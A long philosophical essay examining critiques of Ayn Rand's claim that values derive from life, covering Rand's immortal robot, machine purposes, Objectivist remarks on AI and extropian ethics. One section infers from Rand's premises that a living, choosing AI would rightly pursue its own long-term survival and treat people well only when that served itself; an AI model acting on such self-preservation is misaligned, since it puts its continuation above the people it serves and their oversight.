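Moen considers four attempts to solve the problem and rejects all of them. Rasmussen drops the choice to live and relies on the claim that life is an end in itself. Moen replies that this is biology rather than ethics. An organism's automatic processes may keep it alive, but people aren't obliged to do whatever their bodies prompt them to do. Yawning, for example, doesn't give someone a duty to sleep. And if people's deliberate actions always aimed at life, nobody would need to tell them to pursue it.

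Nathaniel Branden kept the choice to live in the argument, but he thought that a person who acts without taking life as his standard contradicts himself, because all action presupposes valuing life. Moen grants for the sake of argument that anyone who acts values his life to some extent, but a hedonist can value his life, even passionately, and still put pleasure first. If refusing to put life first meant choosing death, then by the same reasoning Rand, who refused to put pleasure first, would have chosen pain.

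The philosopher Irfan Khawaja compared the demands of life to the principle of non-contradiction. He thought people could escape those demands only by giving up self-preservation, just as they can escape the principle only by giving up reasoning. His *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, about a book by another defender of Rand, explains why life might have this special position. People need values because they have needs, and they have needs because a living thing must keep acting to go on existing. But the comparison fails because someone who argues against the principle of non-contradiction has to use it in every sentence, whereas a utilitarian can promote the general happiness for decades without ever treating her own survival as the highest goal.

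Allan Gotthelf, the last of the four, argued that the choice to live is neither necessary nor optional. He compared asking what morally requires it to asking what a number weighs. He said it isn't optional either, because options, such as vanilla or chocolate ice cream, serve a purpose the chooser already has, and no purpose comes before the choice to live. He added that a person still exists after an ordinary choice but not after choosing not to live. Moen thinks the ice cream example gives too narrow an idea of "optional." He adds that euthanasia seems to be a real option for some patients, and that Kantians and utilitarians, who have some other ultimate value, seem to stay alive.

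Moen's own solution is to ask what makes life worth choosing. His answer is happiness. It is rational to choose to live if one can expect more happiness than unhappiness, and irrational if one can't. He supports this with cases where survival either isn't at stake or points the wrong way:

- A patient can buy an anesthetic for $5 before surgery. Without it she will be in agony, but the nurses will strap her down and the operation will go equally well. She clearly has a reason to pay.
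- A condemned man can die in ten minutes by lethal injection or in two days by crucifixion. He should choose the injection, although it gives him a shorter life.
- Someone with a fatal disease that will be painless almost until the end can buy a drug that gives her two or three more months. It costs 75% of her salary and makes her constantly nauseated, so she may sensibly refuse it.

According to Moen, people recognize that happiness is better than suffering rather than choosing to find it so, and most of them couldn't do otherwise. Even Wright's terrorist has reasons to act, as long as he can be happy or miserable. Moen also thinks he can keep life as the standard of ethics, since Rand herself called happiness its purpose. People may become happy by aiming at life, much as an archer hits the bull's-eye by aiming above it. Moen admits that whether this works is a question for psychology.

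Moen's cases show that people have reasons that don't come from survival, but not that all reasons come from happiness. The condemned man might prefer crucifixion if the extra two days gave him time to clear his brother's name. Moen does improve on Rand by replacing a choice that people can refuse with a preference they can hardly help having, the preference for happiness over suffering. But what a person ought to do still depends on the fact that she has this preference, and Moen accepts that nobody could argue a being who was indifferent to happiness and suffering into having values.

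O'Neil also worries about people who accept the proof and ignore it. He imagines catching a burglar who has read Rasmussen's article and agrees that he ought to act according to his nature. The burglar knows that stealing goes against his nature, but he chose to steal anyway. O'Neil takes this as evidence that such a moral law does not bind anyone who defies it. That goes too far, because people can knowingly break a rule that applies to them. But the burglar does resemble the amoralist, and even a perfect proof of Rand's ethics might not change how he acts.

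### Do organisms aim at their own survival?

Rand's argument begins with plants and animals, but evolutionary biology gives a different account of them. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver, spawn and die. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, and it favors an animal's survival only so far as that helps. Huemer uses this against steps 6 and 7, arguing that if biology gives living things any ultimate value, it is spreading their genes. According to *Ari Armstrong's What's Wrong with Objectivist Ethics*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians review of Armstrong's book, Armstrong is generally sympathetic to Rand but agrees that observation easily refutes her generalization.

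The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection will favor an animal that helps its relatives at its own expense. His rule is

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is how much helping reduces the helper's reproduction, and *B* is how much it increases the relatives' reproduction. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a relative has inherited the same copy of a gene.

Suppose a bird lures a fox away from her nest. The fox kills her, but her three chicks survive, and all of them would otherwise have died. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each chick can expect to leave as many offspring as its mother could have left if she had lived. The cost is one life, so *C* = 1, and the benefit is three lives, so *B* = 3. A parent and her offspring are related by one half, so *rB* = ½ × 3 = 1.5. This is more than *C*, so selection will favor genes that lead parents to do this. With two chicks,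 *rB* would equal *C*. With one chick, *rB* would be only 0.5, and selection would favor birds that flew away. If she were saving nieces or nephews, who are related to her by only a quarter, she would have to save at least five for selection to favor the sacrifice. The number of chicks she saves makes no difference to her own survival.

Rand might fall back on her point that an organism's automatic processes merely result in survival. Huemer replies that they also result in body heat, and that a rock rolling downhill gains kinetic energy without valuing it. She needs a way to distinguish survival from the other results.

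Binswanger took up this problem in *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* (1990), a book about explaining what living things do by their goals, as when a plant turns its leaves to catch the sun. His defense of Rand depends on the fact that animals can't choose how to behave. When a bee stings an intruder and dies, her genes are making her do what earlier bees in her hive did. If those bees hadn't stung, the hive would probably have perished before she was born, and she couldn't realistically have descended from them without inheriting the instinct. On this account, the instinct that kills her has also served her survival.

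This argument is ingenious, but it confuses a bee's own sting with the stings of earlier generations. Those earlier stings helped bring her into existence. Her own comes too late for that and kills her, but it helps the hive, where her relatives carry many of the same genes, which explains why the instinct persists. Binswanger's reasoning would also count almost any inherited behavior as serving survival, since no animal would exist if its ancestors had behaved very differently. Rand's premise is false as a description of what natural selection has produced, though it still has defenders, including Ho (2017), whose dissertation argues that the only end of a living thing is to survive.

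Neera Badhwar points out, in Cato Unbound's *Does Rand Presuppose Egoism or Argue for Egoism?* (2010), that even if survival were our biological goal, it wouldn't follow that we ought to choose life. The same applies to genes. A man has no duty to donate as much sperm as he can just because that would spread his genes. Badhwar thinks Rand avoids this mistake by basing ethics on the choice to live. Rand can therefore give up her claim about living things in general and keep what she says about the needs of people who have chosen to live, but she can no longer say that nature singles out survival as the thing to choose.

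### Does living mean living well?

If choosing to live means only wanting not to die, it is difficult to derive Rand's virtues from that choice. Saint-André asks whether people would die sooner without the self-esteem, friendship and art that Kelley thinks they need, and notes that it isn't clear how anyone would prove that they would. Loneliness may well shorten people's lives, but refusing to accept unearned guilt, which Rand counts as part of pride, is less likely to lengthen them.

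Long says more bluntly that if the goal is merely to live a human life that involves some reasoning, Hitler achieved it, because he was human and alive and could reason well enough "to find his way to the bathroom".

Rand's answer was that people must survive "*qua* man", which Huemer considers a fudge because her premises are about literal survival. If "life" had meant the life proper to a rational being from the start, step 6 would be false, since a potato plant never acts to keep such a life. Huemer also asks how we can know what is proper to a rational being. If the test is survival, "*qua* man" adds nothing, and if the test is whether a life is fit for man *qua* man, the definition is circular.

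Moen makes a similar point with other animals. A man who tries to live like a snail, a hippopotamus or a bed bug will soon die, so in one sense he does have to live as a human being. But he can't infer from this which of the many lives open to a human being he should prefer.

Rasmussen believes these critics have the wrong idea of life. In Cato Unbound (2010), he calls the survival reading "most implausible", because a living thing is always alive as a particular kind of thing, such as an oak, a wolf or a human being. He had concluded in 1980 that whether an organism has achieved its life depends on what kind of thing it is. A person who ignores the needs of human nature may still be alive, but he is "a metaphysical misfit" who gets by on luck or on other people's good behavior. Huemer objected that many people plainly exist without flourishing. In *The Other Shoe has Dropped and Some Parting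 Comments* (2010), Rasmussen agreed but said the issue was whether such people are "actualized". He therefore reads Rand as a perfectionist, someone who thinks the good life consists in developing human nature.

Rasmussen reasons from the truism that nothing can be alive without being some kind of living thing to the conclusion that an organism succeeds by being an outstanding example of its kind. This doesn't follow. *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008), a blog post about his and Den Uyl's reply to Nozick, offers a parallel. Every human being lives in some particular place, but that doesn't show that where a person lives determines what it is for her life to succeed.

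Long starts with the goal of living in a human manner, rather than trying to derive flourishing from survival. If some lives are more fully human than others, they are better candidates for that goal, and merely surviving is not enough. He thinks this is what makes Rand's theory attractive, although other parts of it pull her toward making survival the goal. A section of *Reason and Value*, his longer comparison of Rand and Aristotle, is titled "Hobbes in the Head, Aristotle in the Heart".

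Long's version makes much better sense of Rand's heroes, but it leaves open which activities are the most human. People gossip, worship and fight wars as well as doing productive work. On the prevailing neo-Aristotelian view, as Ho describes it, a living thing's end is to be a good instance of its species, which usually includes reproducing and helping other members of the species. Rand would have to explain why reasoning belongs to the human good and helping others for their own sake doesn't. If she says that reasoning keeps people alive, she has returned to survival as the standard. If she says that a good human life obviously consists of rationality, productiveness and pride, she has assumed the virtues she set out to prove. Den Uyl and Rasmussen now distinguish their own perfectionism from Objectivism, though Bissell thinks the two aren't very different.

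### What follows for people who do want to live

Some of Rand's claims hold up well as conditionals. If a person wants to stay alive, she has a reason to do what staying alive requires, and the facts determine what that is, as they do for the settler with her seed potatoes. Nearly everyone has this kind of reason, including people like the nun and the utilitarian who care about other things more than survival, because they have to eat to pursue those things. But the reason applies only as far as their goals depend on their being alive. A father who wants very much to live can still run into a burning house to save his daughter without making a mistake in reasoning.

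If someone makes a long life her highest goal, the facts support more conclusions about what she should do. She should look after her health, plan years ahead, face unwelcome evidence and learn to do something useful. All this is close to what Rand meant by rationality and productiveness. But the goal doesn't imply that she must never deceive anyone or evade a fact, since an occasional lapse may do her no harm and may even help.

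If a person's goal is to flourish as a rational and productive being, Rand's virtues follow almost immediately, because the goal already contains most of them. But facts about what a goal requires guide a person only if she has that goal, and Rand didn't show that reason requires anyone to have this one. A perfectly rational agent who wanted something else could accept nearly everything Rand says about survival and use it to stay alive while pursuing that other goal.

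## Could an immortal person or a machine have values on Rand's account?

To support her claim that only living things have values, Rand asks the reader to imagine an "immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but cannot be damaged or changed. Such a robot would have nothing to gain or lose, so she concludes in "The Objectivist Ethics", in a passage reprinted by the Ayn Rand Institute, that it "could have no interests and no goals".

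The robot does as much as a person does, so if it has no values, the reason can't be inactivity, as it could be for a stone. Rand thinks the reason is that the robot cannot die. The example is meant to connect value with life, and the rest of her argument depends on that connection.

Rand's thought experiment changes at least two things at once. Her robot can't die, and nothing can affect it. If she meant literally that it can't change "in any respect", it can't learn anything, remember yesterday or enjoy a song. Such a robot plausibly has no values, but perhaps because nothing affects it rather than because it can't die. An immortal being that could feel pain would still seem to have a reason to want a toothache to stop.

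In his letter to Nozick, published in Check Your Premises, Binswanger said that the robot feels no pleasure or pain because feeling them would violate the conditions of the example. He added that Objectivists think pleasure and pain are based on life anyway. He is right about the conditions, but then the example doesn't cover immortal beings that can suffer. His second point is about where pain comes from, which doesn't change whether it hurts.

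### Living without a time limit

The extropians hoped to live indefinitely, so Rand's robot example posed a problem for any of them who admired her. If things matter to people only because they can die, a cure for aging might seem to take away the point of living. Gennady Stolyarov, a supporter of life extension who agrees with most of Rand's principles, says that Objectivists who aren't transhumanists often argue this way. He answers them in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

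Stolyarov's main reply is that living indefinitely doesn't make anyone indestructible. A woman who never aged could still die in a plane crash. She would also need repeated treatments to reverse the damage to her body, and she could refuse them. Few people today worry about the next ice age, but someone who expected to live for a hundred thousand years would have to plan for it, and for supervolcanoes and asteroids as well.

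He adds that some animals hardly age, and imagines rational beings descended from tortoises instead of primates. It would be odd if their lives lacked a kind of value that human lives have, just because human bodies wear out sooner.

This is a good answer for people who don't age but can be killed. Rand said that life "depends on a specific course of action", not that it has to end by a certain date. A settler who never aged would still need to save her seed potatoes.

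A person with backup copies is a harder case. Suppose a woman has uploaded her mind to a computer and saves a copy every night. One evening a fire destroys the machine running her, and the next morning her friends start the copy. Whether she has died depends on what she is. If she is the particular process that was running on the first machine, she is dead, and the copy is someone else with her memories. In that case she faced the same alternative of life or death as everyone else.

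If she is instead the pattern that all the copies share, she has lost only a day. Her survival still depends on action, because somebody has to pay for and repair the computers. But most of what she does on an ordinary afternoon no longer affects whether she survives, so Binswanger's claim that there is no "spare time" in regard to life is hard to maintain. She might still be very upset about losing that day, especially if it was the day she got engaged.

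Taylor Belrose, a former AI researcher who isn't an Objectivist, thinks that copying makes a much deeper difference. In *AIs are not people* (2026), Belrose contrasts living creatures, which have "no pause button", with software that people can copy, reset and rerun as often as they like, and concludes that an AI can never be conscious or have moral status. If so, the uploaded woman is no longer a person. But being able to restore something seems only to limit how much it can lose. If hospitals could restore murder victims from last night's copy, murder would be less terrible, but people would still want to avoid being murdered.

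The last case is a being that nothing can destroy. Stolyarov thinks even this being could have values. He imagines one that thinks like a human being and has a body that instantly repairs any injury. It might paint a picture to see its thoughts take some outward form, or it might play games. He quotes Rand's remark that "Achieving life is not the equivalent of avoiding death."

Stolyarov changes Rand's example by using a painter that can be pleased or bored, unlike her robot. But his version is the better test, because it takes away only the possibility of dying. On the survival reading of Rand, the painter has no standard of value, because nothing it does can affect its survival. On the flourishing reading, it has one, because it can live well or badly. Moen's surgical patient has good reason to pay $5 for an anesthetic that won't affect her chances of survival. This suggests that Stolyarov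 is right, because how things feel can matter to someone even when her life isn't at stake.

### Nozick's programmed machine

According to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism*, Nozick asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. This objection doesn't depend on feelings. For example, a machine that looks after the paintings in a museum might fetch a bucket whenever it detects a leak in the roof, even though the leak will do the machine no harm. If the machine values dry paintings, Rand is wrong to say that a thing must have something to gain or lose before it can have values. People seem to have such values too. Some leave money to protect forests they will never visit.

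Binswanger replied by applying his distinction between goals and mere effects to a robot that gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it walks. If we set aside what its designers wanted, he argued, the robot has no goals, because neither the piles nor the footprints do it any good, and so nothing makes the piles its goal rather than the footprints.

Nozick had also asked why the robot couldn't read *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing and act on Objectivist values. Binswanger answered that one of the arguments it would find convincing is the argument that it can't have values. He added, more seriously, that the robot might start moving differently after reading the book, but this would have "no value significance" because the results would make no difference to it. People living near the robot would probably care more about the change in its behavior than about whether that change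 counted as valuing.

Binswanger also complained that philosophers can use science-fiction counterexamples to demolish any position, because every statement has a context that they ignore. The complaint may be fair about some philosophers, but Rand brought up the robot herself. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* defends Rand but criticizes the example, since an indestructible robot would break the laws of physics. It argues instead that living things can have problems, unlike things such as rocks.

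That is a sensible distinction between people and rocks, but it doesn't settle whether machines can have values. The Stanford Encyclopedia, in a passage that Check Your Premises reprints, objects that real robots, unlike Rand's, can come to harm, sometimes because they fail to do their own work properly, and so "quite straightforwardly" they can have values. A robot on Mars that lets dust cover its solar panels will soon stop working. If having values depends on being vulnerable, Rand's example rules out values only for an invulnerable machine, which nobody could build.

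*Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* also includes an email from Elliot Temple, another defender of Rand, with a stranger argument. Temple imagines people who want as much death in the universe as possible. They would have to reach all the other solar systems before killing themselves, so they would need space travel, and to develop it they would need capitalism and peace. Temple therefore thinks that anyone who takes a big enough goal seriously will have to live as an Objectivist for the next million years, and will probably find a better goal in the meantime.

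Temple is partly joking, but the argument explains why a programmed machine might protect itself. The museum machine can't fetch buckets if it is broken, so surviving helps it do its job whether or not survival is its goal. The argument isn't very reassuring about the people who want to kill everything, because they would keep the peace only while it was useful to them. Temple gives no reason why they would have to change their minds before then.

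### Purposes without life

Control theory, the study of systems that hold something steady, offers a way to tell the piles from the footprints without asking what keeps the robot alive. The extropian Mark Crosby brought it into a discussion of Rand in *Re: Objectivism and Extropianism* (1998), his 7 May reply to a summary of Objectivism on the extropians list. He admitted that he hadn't read any books on the subject and worked from a web page by Mark J. Gardner. According to Gardner, valuing is "solely an attribute of animate matter", because inanimate matter has nothing to act for.

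Crosby contrasted this, "just for fun," with an essay by William T. Powers, who had been working on control systems since the early 1950s. Powers wrote that in a model of such a system "a purpose is simply a reference signal". The system doesn't have to think about its purpose or put it into words.

A thermostat is a familiar example. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C. That setting is the reference signal. The thermostat's sensor reads 17°C, and the thermostat compares the two:

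error = reference − reading = 20 − 17 = 3

The thermostat switches on the heating because the room is three degrees too cold, and switches it off when the error reaches zero. If somebody opens a window, the reading falls and the heating comes back on. Strictly speaking, the thermostat controls the reading, so if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the room will get cold. In Powers's terms, the system's purpose is to keep an effect of the environment on its sensors at a certain level.

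Suppose the stone-gathering robot has a reference signal of ten stones to a pile. If someone kicks three away, the robot counts seven and fetches three more, but if someone rakes over its footprints, it carries on as before. The pile is therefore a goal in a way the footprints aren't, even though neither does the robot any good. Rand's own robot couldn't behave like this, because registering a missing stone would change it, and it can't change.

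Powers also reversed Rand's view that life makes values possible, proposing that purpose is "the very basis of life". Crosby mentions his example of molecules in a solution, which can form a very simple control system. If Powers is right, living things are alive partly because they already control things such as their own chemistry, and there is no reason why only living things should be able to control things.

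An Objectivist could reply that a thermostat is no better off at 20°C than at 5°C, and that the person who benefits is the householder, who also chose the setting. This seems right. Control theory explains what it is to pursue something, but not what makes anything good for the pursuer. Huemer distinguished the same two senses of "value" in his criticism of Rand. Crosby's post gives a strong reason to reject the claim that only living things have purposes, but Rand could still say that only living things can benefit from achieving them.

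### What Objectivists have said about AI

The most direct recent answer from an Objectivist is *Talking with an AI about whether it's conscious* (Gardner, 2025), a blog post by Mark Gardner, a software developer. It isn't clear whether he is the Gardner whose web page Crosby had quoted. The post describes an argument he had with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. He then got Claude to write it up as an essay from Claude's point of view, so Claude wrote most of the words even though the position is Gardner's.

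Gardner told Claude, "I'm a consciousness and you're an expensive language predictor." He first argued that Claude can't perceive anything and therefore has no contact with reality. Claude replied that people's eyes also turn light into signals that their brains have to process, and that text carries information about the world too. The essay then points out that a person who reaches for a coffee cup gets feedback from the cup, whereas Claude only turns symbols into other symbols. This distinction is weak because a program that runs its own code and fixes it when it crashes also gets feedback. The essay also describes a hypothetical robot that has sensors and moving parts but still isn't alive.

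An argument about life finally persuades Gardner. Organisms have to keep working to stay alive, and consciousness helps the more complex ones do this when fixed responses aren't enough. Pleasure and pain make them care about the outcome. Claude doesn't have to keep itself going, so nothing is at stake for it and it can't care about anything. The essay describes its refusal of a harmful request as "conditioning, not care". Gardner extends the argument to art, which Rand defined in terms of the artist's value-judgments, and concludes that an AI can't be an artist.

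This argument is close to Binswanger's about the stone-gathering robot and has the same limits. Claude may have no welfare, but that doesn't tell us whether it reliably refuses harmful requests. Claude's agreement with Gardner isn't much evidence either, since the essay describes Claude's contributions as text that predicts human approval.

The Ayn Rand Institute has discussed AI mostly as a political and cultural issue. Its podcast *Marketing AI without Empowering Resentment* (2026) was about AI companies' publicity campaigns, with topics including misuse and "invalid regulatory concerns". In June, *From Sanders to the Trump White House* (2026) covered Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an AI wealth fund and a White House order to block access to Anthropic's newest models. The institute also discussed self-driving cars and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The topics it lists for these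 episodes do not include whether an AI can value or choose.

*The Origin of Life, Agency, Purpose* (2025), another of its podcasts, was closer to the subject. It discussed a book on the scientist Terrence Deacon's theory of how living things came to have purposes, and recommended Binswanger's book on goals in biology. Its listed topics include free will and moral philosophy, but not machines.

Objectivists had dismissed fears about AI some years earlier. The institute's *Threats to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called doomsday scenarios arbitrary and "philosophically invalid". The economist George Reisman argued in *Capitalism Magazine* (2023) that intelligence belongs to living organisms, which perceive the world through their senses and act on it with their bodies. He said computers have no senses or limbs, so they can affect the world only through the people who control them.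 But a self-driving car has cameras and wheels, and it can run someone over whether or not it counts as intelligent.

Some readers of *The Objective Standard*, an Objectivist magazine, have raised the question on its forum. *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Different From Ayn Rand's Immortal Robot?* asks whether people who worry about AI are assuming that it would be alive, conscious and able to choose. Nobody replied. Another member, Basberg, posted *I asked an AI (Claude) about 'Life as a standard for Value'*, which quotes Claude as saying that a self-aware AI might need its own standard of value because it would survive by different means. Claude's answer tells us little about what Objectivists believe, but it is a reasonable application of Rand's premises.

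*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a parody in which Rand judges a debate about AI risk between the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Robbins's Rand grants that a machine might have goals its builders didn't intend, but insists that it "wants nothing". These statements are consistent only if a machine can have a goal without wanting anything. A thermostat arguably does, but in that case a machine's lack of wants is no reason to think it is safe.

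### What Rand's theory would imply about an AI's values

Rand didn't apply her theory to AI in "The Objectivist Ethics", so this is an inference from her premises. She defined life as "a process of self-sustaining and self-generated action". An AI that relies entirely on engineers to keep it running isn't alive by this definition, so on her theory it has no values.

A machine with no values in Rand's sense could still be dangerous. The stone-gathering robot might take stones from the walls of somebody's house. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because Rand's ethics gives reasons only to those who have chosen to live, and the robot has no life to choose. It might understand her whole argument, correctly conclude that the argument didn't apply to it, and keep collecting stones.

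An AI that had to earn money to pay for its computers, and would shut down forever if it failed, would come much closer to Rand's definition, though people disagree about whether any machine could be alive. Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, maintains that AI is already alive by any working definition drawn from biology. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness is inseparable from biological life. Even if Seth is right, that wouldn't settle whether this AI has values, because Rand thought that plants have values and didn't think they were conscious.

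If the AI does count as alive, its standard of value is its own life, not ours. Electricity and spare parts are good for it, much as potato leaves are good for Colorado beetles. Crosby wrote in his post that keeping himself alive sometimes involved destroying other life, and the same could be true of the AI.

The AI's ability to choose would also matter. Binswanger told Nozick that morality begins with choice, so an AI that maintained itself automatically would have values but no morality, like the beetles. If it could choose, and chose to live, then under Rand's ethics it should pursue its own long-term survival as rationally as it could. It would have a reason to treat people well only if doing so served its own life.

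## How much of extropian ethics came from Rand?

Max More kept rewriting *The Extropian Principles*, a short statement of what extropians believed. He posted version 2.6 to the mailing list in July 1996 because many newer subscribers might never have read the statement. It set out attitudes that self-described extropians shared "to various degrees", and recommended *Atlas Shrugged* among the first ten books to read (More, 1996).

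The leading extropian therefore thought newcomers should read Rand, but it is harder to say what he and the others took from her. Many people admire reason and free markets without having read her, and a reader can enjoy the novel without believing that values follow from the facts of life.

### The Extropian Principles

Version 2.6 has five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. A good deal of it resembles Rand's ethics. More writes that extropians live by their own judgment and don't blame others for the results of their own free actions. They want "neither to rule others nor to be ruled". They reject coercion even when it is meant to protect the person coerced, partly because it weakens the connection between people's choices and their consequences. They have self-esteem without being self-satisfied, since they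 can always imagine a better self. This is close to what Rand called "moral ambitiousness".

The extropian case for markets draws more on Hayek than on Rand. Max More argues that prices contain more information than any person or organization could gather, so central planners will always know too little. Rand's main argument was that a mind can't work under threat. More also hopes that society will evolve beyond democracy towards a "polycentric system" in which no single authority holds power, whereas Rand wanted one government to protect everybody's rights.

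More never derives values from the needs of living things. His account of evolution is a little like Rand's, with mindless matter giving rise to chemical reactions, then instinct, then conscious learning and finally concepts. Rand moved through a similar sequence, from plants to people, to ask what each kind of organism needs to stay alive. More uses his to show a direction, which extropians want to continue and speed up. He doesn't explain why anyone ought to continue it, and the fact that evolution produced cleverer brains isn't enough of a reason, since it also produced tapeworms.

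Extropianism also has a different goal from Rand's ethics. Rand's standard of value is the agent's own life. Extropianism is "the philosophy that seeks to increase extropy", which version 2.6 defines as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. A company or a civilization could have more or less of most of these. More's only account of where a person's values come from is that extropians choose them "reflectively", standing firm when they have to and adapting when conditions change.

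Other versions of the principles don't fill the gap. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) redefined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and said that transhumanists, like humanists, favor values centered on "our well being". In version 3.11, which the Extropy Institute issued in 2003, extropy is a metaphor for everything that contributes to "our flourishing". That sounds like the flourishing reading of Rand, but More starts from flourishing and doesn't try to prove that people should aim at it.

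### What else was on the reading list

More's reading list has *Atlas Shrugged* ninth among its first ten books, but only because he put the two novels last. He warned that listing a book didn't imply full agreement with it. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues listed the same ten in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* and said they covered the basics of extropian thought "pretty well". None of Rand's essays is on the list, so a newcomer who worked through it would have met her ethics in John Galt's speech in *Atlas Shrugged*.

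Several other books on the list offered different routes to the same politics, or a different view of life:

- David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, one of the first ten, argues that private firms could provide everything governments do, including courts and police. Friedman relies mostly on the good results he expects, and hardly at all on a theory of what is good for a living thing.
- David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* treats moral rules as limits that self-interested people would rationally accept, because everyone does better if everyone accepts them.
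- Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea* uses a similar agreement to defend libertarian rights.
- Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, also one of the first ten, explains organisms as the means by which genes get themselves copied.

Gauthier and Narveson start, as Rand does, with people looking after their own interests. But their theories don't apply to a settler living alone, who Rand thought badly needed morality. Dawkins is even harder to combine with Rand, since he contradicts her premise that all of an organism's functions serve its own life. An extropian could reject coercion because of Friedman, Gauthier or Narveson, without any influence from Rand.

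The list isn't a reliable measure of influence, though. It leaves out Hayek and Nietzsche, and More drew on both.

More started to revise the reading list in October 1997, and *Extropian Principles reading list* (More, 1997) asked members to suggest one or two crucial books on each subject. Lee Daniel Crocker proposed two more by Rand, *The Fountainhead* and the novella *Anthem*, which he considered her most readable work. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer who had been devoted to her fiction at nineteen or twenty, warned that seeing her name on the strongly recommended list would instantly turn some newcomers away.

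### More's "rational values"

The Principles are weak evidence about whether More accepted Rand's argument, because manifestos rarely contain proofs. His posts to the mailing list are much better evidence, and they show that he accepted a version of it.

In July 1996 a member named Tim asked how to get from "is" to "ought". Before answering, More went over Rand's distinction between intrinsic, subjective and objective values. He explained that if service to others had intrinsic value, people ought to serve others even if they didn't want to and it was bad for them. He agreed with Rand that no values are intrinsic. Eric Watt Forste, another member, replied that he didn't significantly disagree with her about that either.

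More said the answer he outlined fitted what he took to be "the core of Ayn Rand's argument", although he disliked some of the ways she had put it. He preferred to call values "rational". By this he meant that whether a value is rational depends on what works for people under actual conditions, so it may stop being rational if the world changes. He wrote that radical self-transformation was neither possible nor desirable for early humans, but he was certain that it was a rational value by 1996. He thought one could argue the same for many extropian values, but he didn't try to there.

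He went further in October 1997, in a long debate about whether morality is objective. Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, had argued that morality comes from living with other people. Burch said that anyone who wants to live in society must practice reciprocity and not start the use of force, because a society of thieves couldn't last. He thought a true hermit could do no moral wrong. He also allowed that there could be no morality for an infinitely powerful being, since it would have no society to live in.

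Max More enjoyed the post but said that some virtues are rationally defensible even on a desert island, as Rand had insisted. He assumed only that a person wants to live and be happy. He argued that such a person has a reason to be persistent, patient, courageous, rational and alert, because these traits will help under almost any conditions. He called the assumption trivial and said it allows the is-ought barrier "to be bridged".

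This is recognizably the argument of Rand's "Causality Versus Duty", but More starts from a desire, where Rand starts from a choice. He also includes happiness in his starting assumption along with survival, so he doesn't have to argue from staying alive to living well, which was one of the weakest steps in Rand's argument.

Four days later, More wrote that if a person thinks carefully and still doesn't share the basic values of survival and flourishing, "then I cannot argue with them". Kelley and Binswanger had accepted something similar about people who don't choose to live. More openly concluded that, in that sense, morality "is not objective or universal".

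His example was vampires. If they existed and could survive only by killing humans for their blood, they would be right to attack us and we would be right to defend ourselves. He thought human beings were too much alike for their moralities to diverge this way. But he added that if AIs emerged with radically different basic motivations, some of their rational morality might be "quite different from ours".

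More also suspected that almost everyone who gave up religion would reach broadly similar ethical conclusions. This seems too optimistic. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham did without religion as thoroughly as Rand did, but he concluded that people should promote the general happiness, which she considered a disastrous mistake.

He had once been more skeptical about morality. By his later account, "Morality or Reality", his 1988 article in the first issue of *Extropy*, rejected morality much as Delmar England, his opponent in the 1997 debate, did. England believed that all morality makes the individual subordinate to some higher being. In 1997 More still agreed that what most people call morality is ungrounded and hostile to the individual, but he now thought there could be a better kind.

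Max More's posts are the most direct evidence that any extropian ethics came from Rand, because he names her and says what he agrees with. But they don't show what the whole movement believed. Burch, who held a leading position in the same institute, based morality on something else. More also thought that another participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was suggesting an absolute morality that didn't depend on the nature of the living being.

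### The 1998 discussion of Objectivism

In May 1998 Daniel Ust, who posted under the name Technotranscendence, asked the list how compatible Objectivism and extropianism were. He said he knew many members sympathized with Objectivism, and he considered himself an Objectivist or at least "heavily colored by Objectivism".

Kathryn Aegis replied that people interested in either set of ideas seemed to attend the same lectures, along with some libertarians. Because Rand couldn't stand libertarians, dinner conversations sometimes got noisy. Ust called Rand's views on libertarianism silly and thought people should separate the thinker from the ideas. Crosby hadn't read any Objectivist works but liked the free-market politics that seemed to result from them. He was also drawn to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who emphasized knowledge that people can't fully put into words.

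In another post, Ust listed Objectivism's main tenets. He explained that Rand and others in her camp don't separate facts from values but "believe value to be derived from fact". When Crosby objected that even simple control systems have purposes, Ust defended the connection between value and life. He said that a plant helps itself stay alive by turning its leaves to the light, but his car's existence doesn't depend on whether the cruise control holds a steady speed.

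So extropians did discuss Rand's derivation of values. But Ust described it as something Objectivists believe and explained it to people who might not agree, which he would hardly have needed to do if it had been a common premise of the movement.

### Pancritical rationalism

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had answered Ust's opening question in one sentence, saying that More discussed some of this at the beginning of his essay on pancritical rationalism. More had given the essay as a talk at the first Extropy conference in 1994.

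*Dynamic Faith in Pancritical Rationalism* (Cannon, 2011) quotes the essay at length. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, had argued in comments on a magazine's website that science depends on trust too and that faith is inescapable. Max More disagreed and referred him to the essay. In its opening passages, More says that Objectivists officially opposed blind faith, dogma and unquestioned authority, and admired people who thought for themselves, but that in practice they had become true believers suffering from "a hardening of the orthodoxies". He blames this on their belief that the system was complete, which meant they never went back to improve its starting assumptions.

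Pancritical rationalism is an answer to an old puzzle about reasons. Suppose a woman says a bridge is safe and cites an engineer's report. A friend can ask why she trusts the report, then why she trusts whatever she offers in support of it, and so on. Her reasons must go on forever, circle back on themselves, or stop at something she simply accepts. If they stop, even the most rational people seem to take something on faith.

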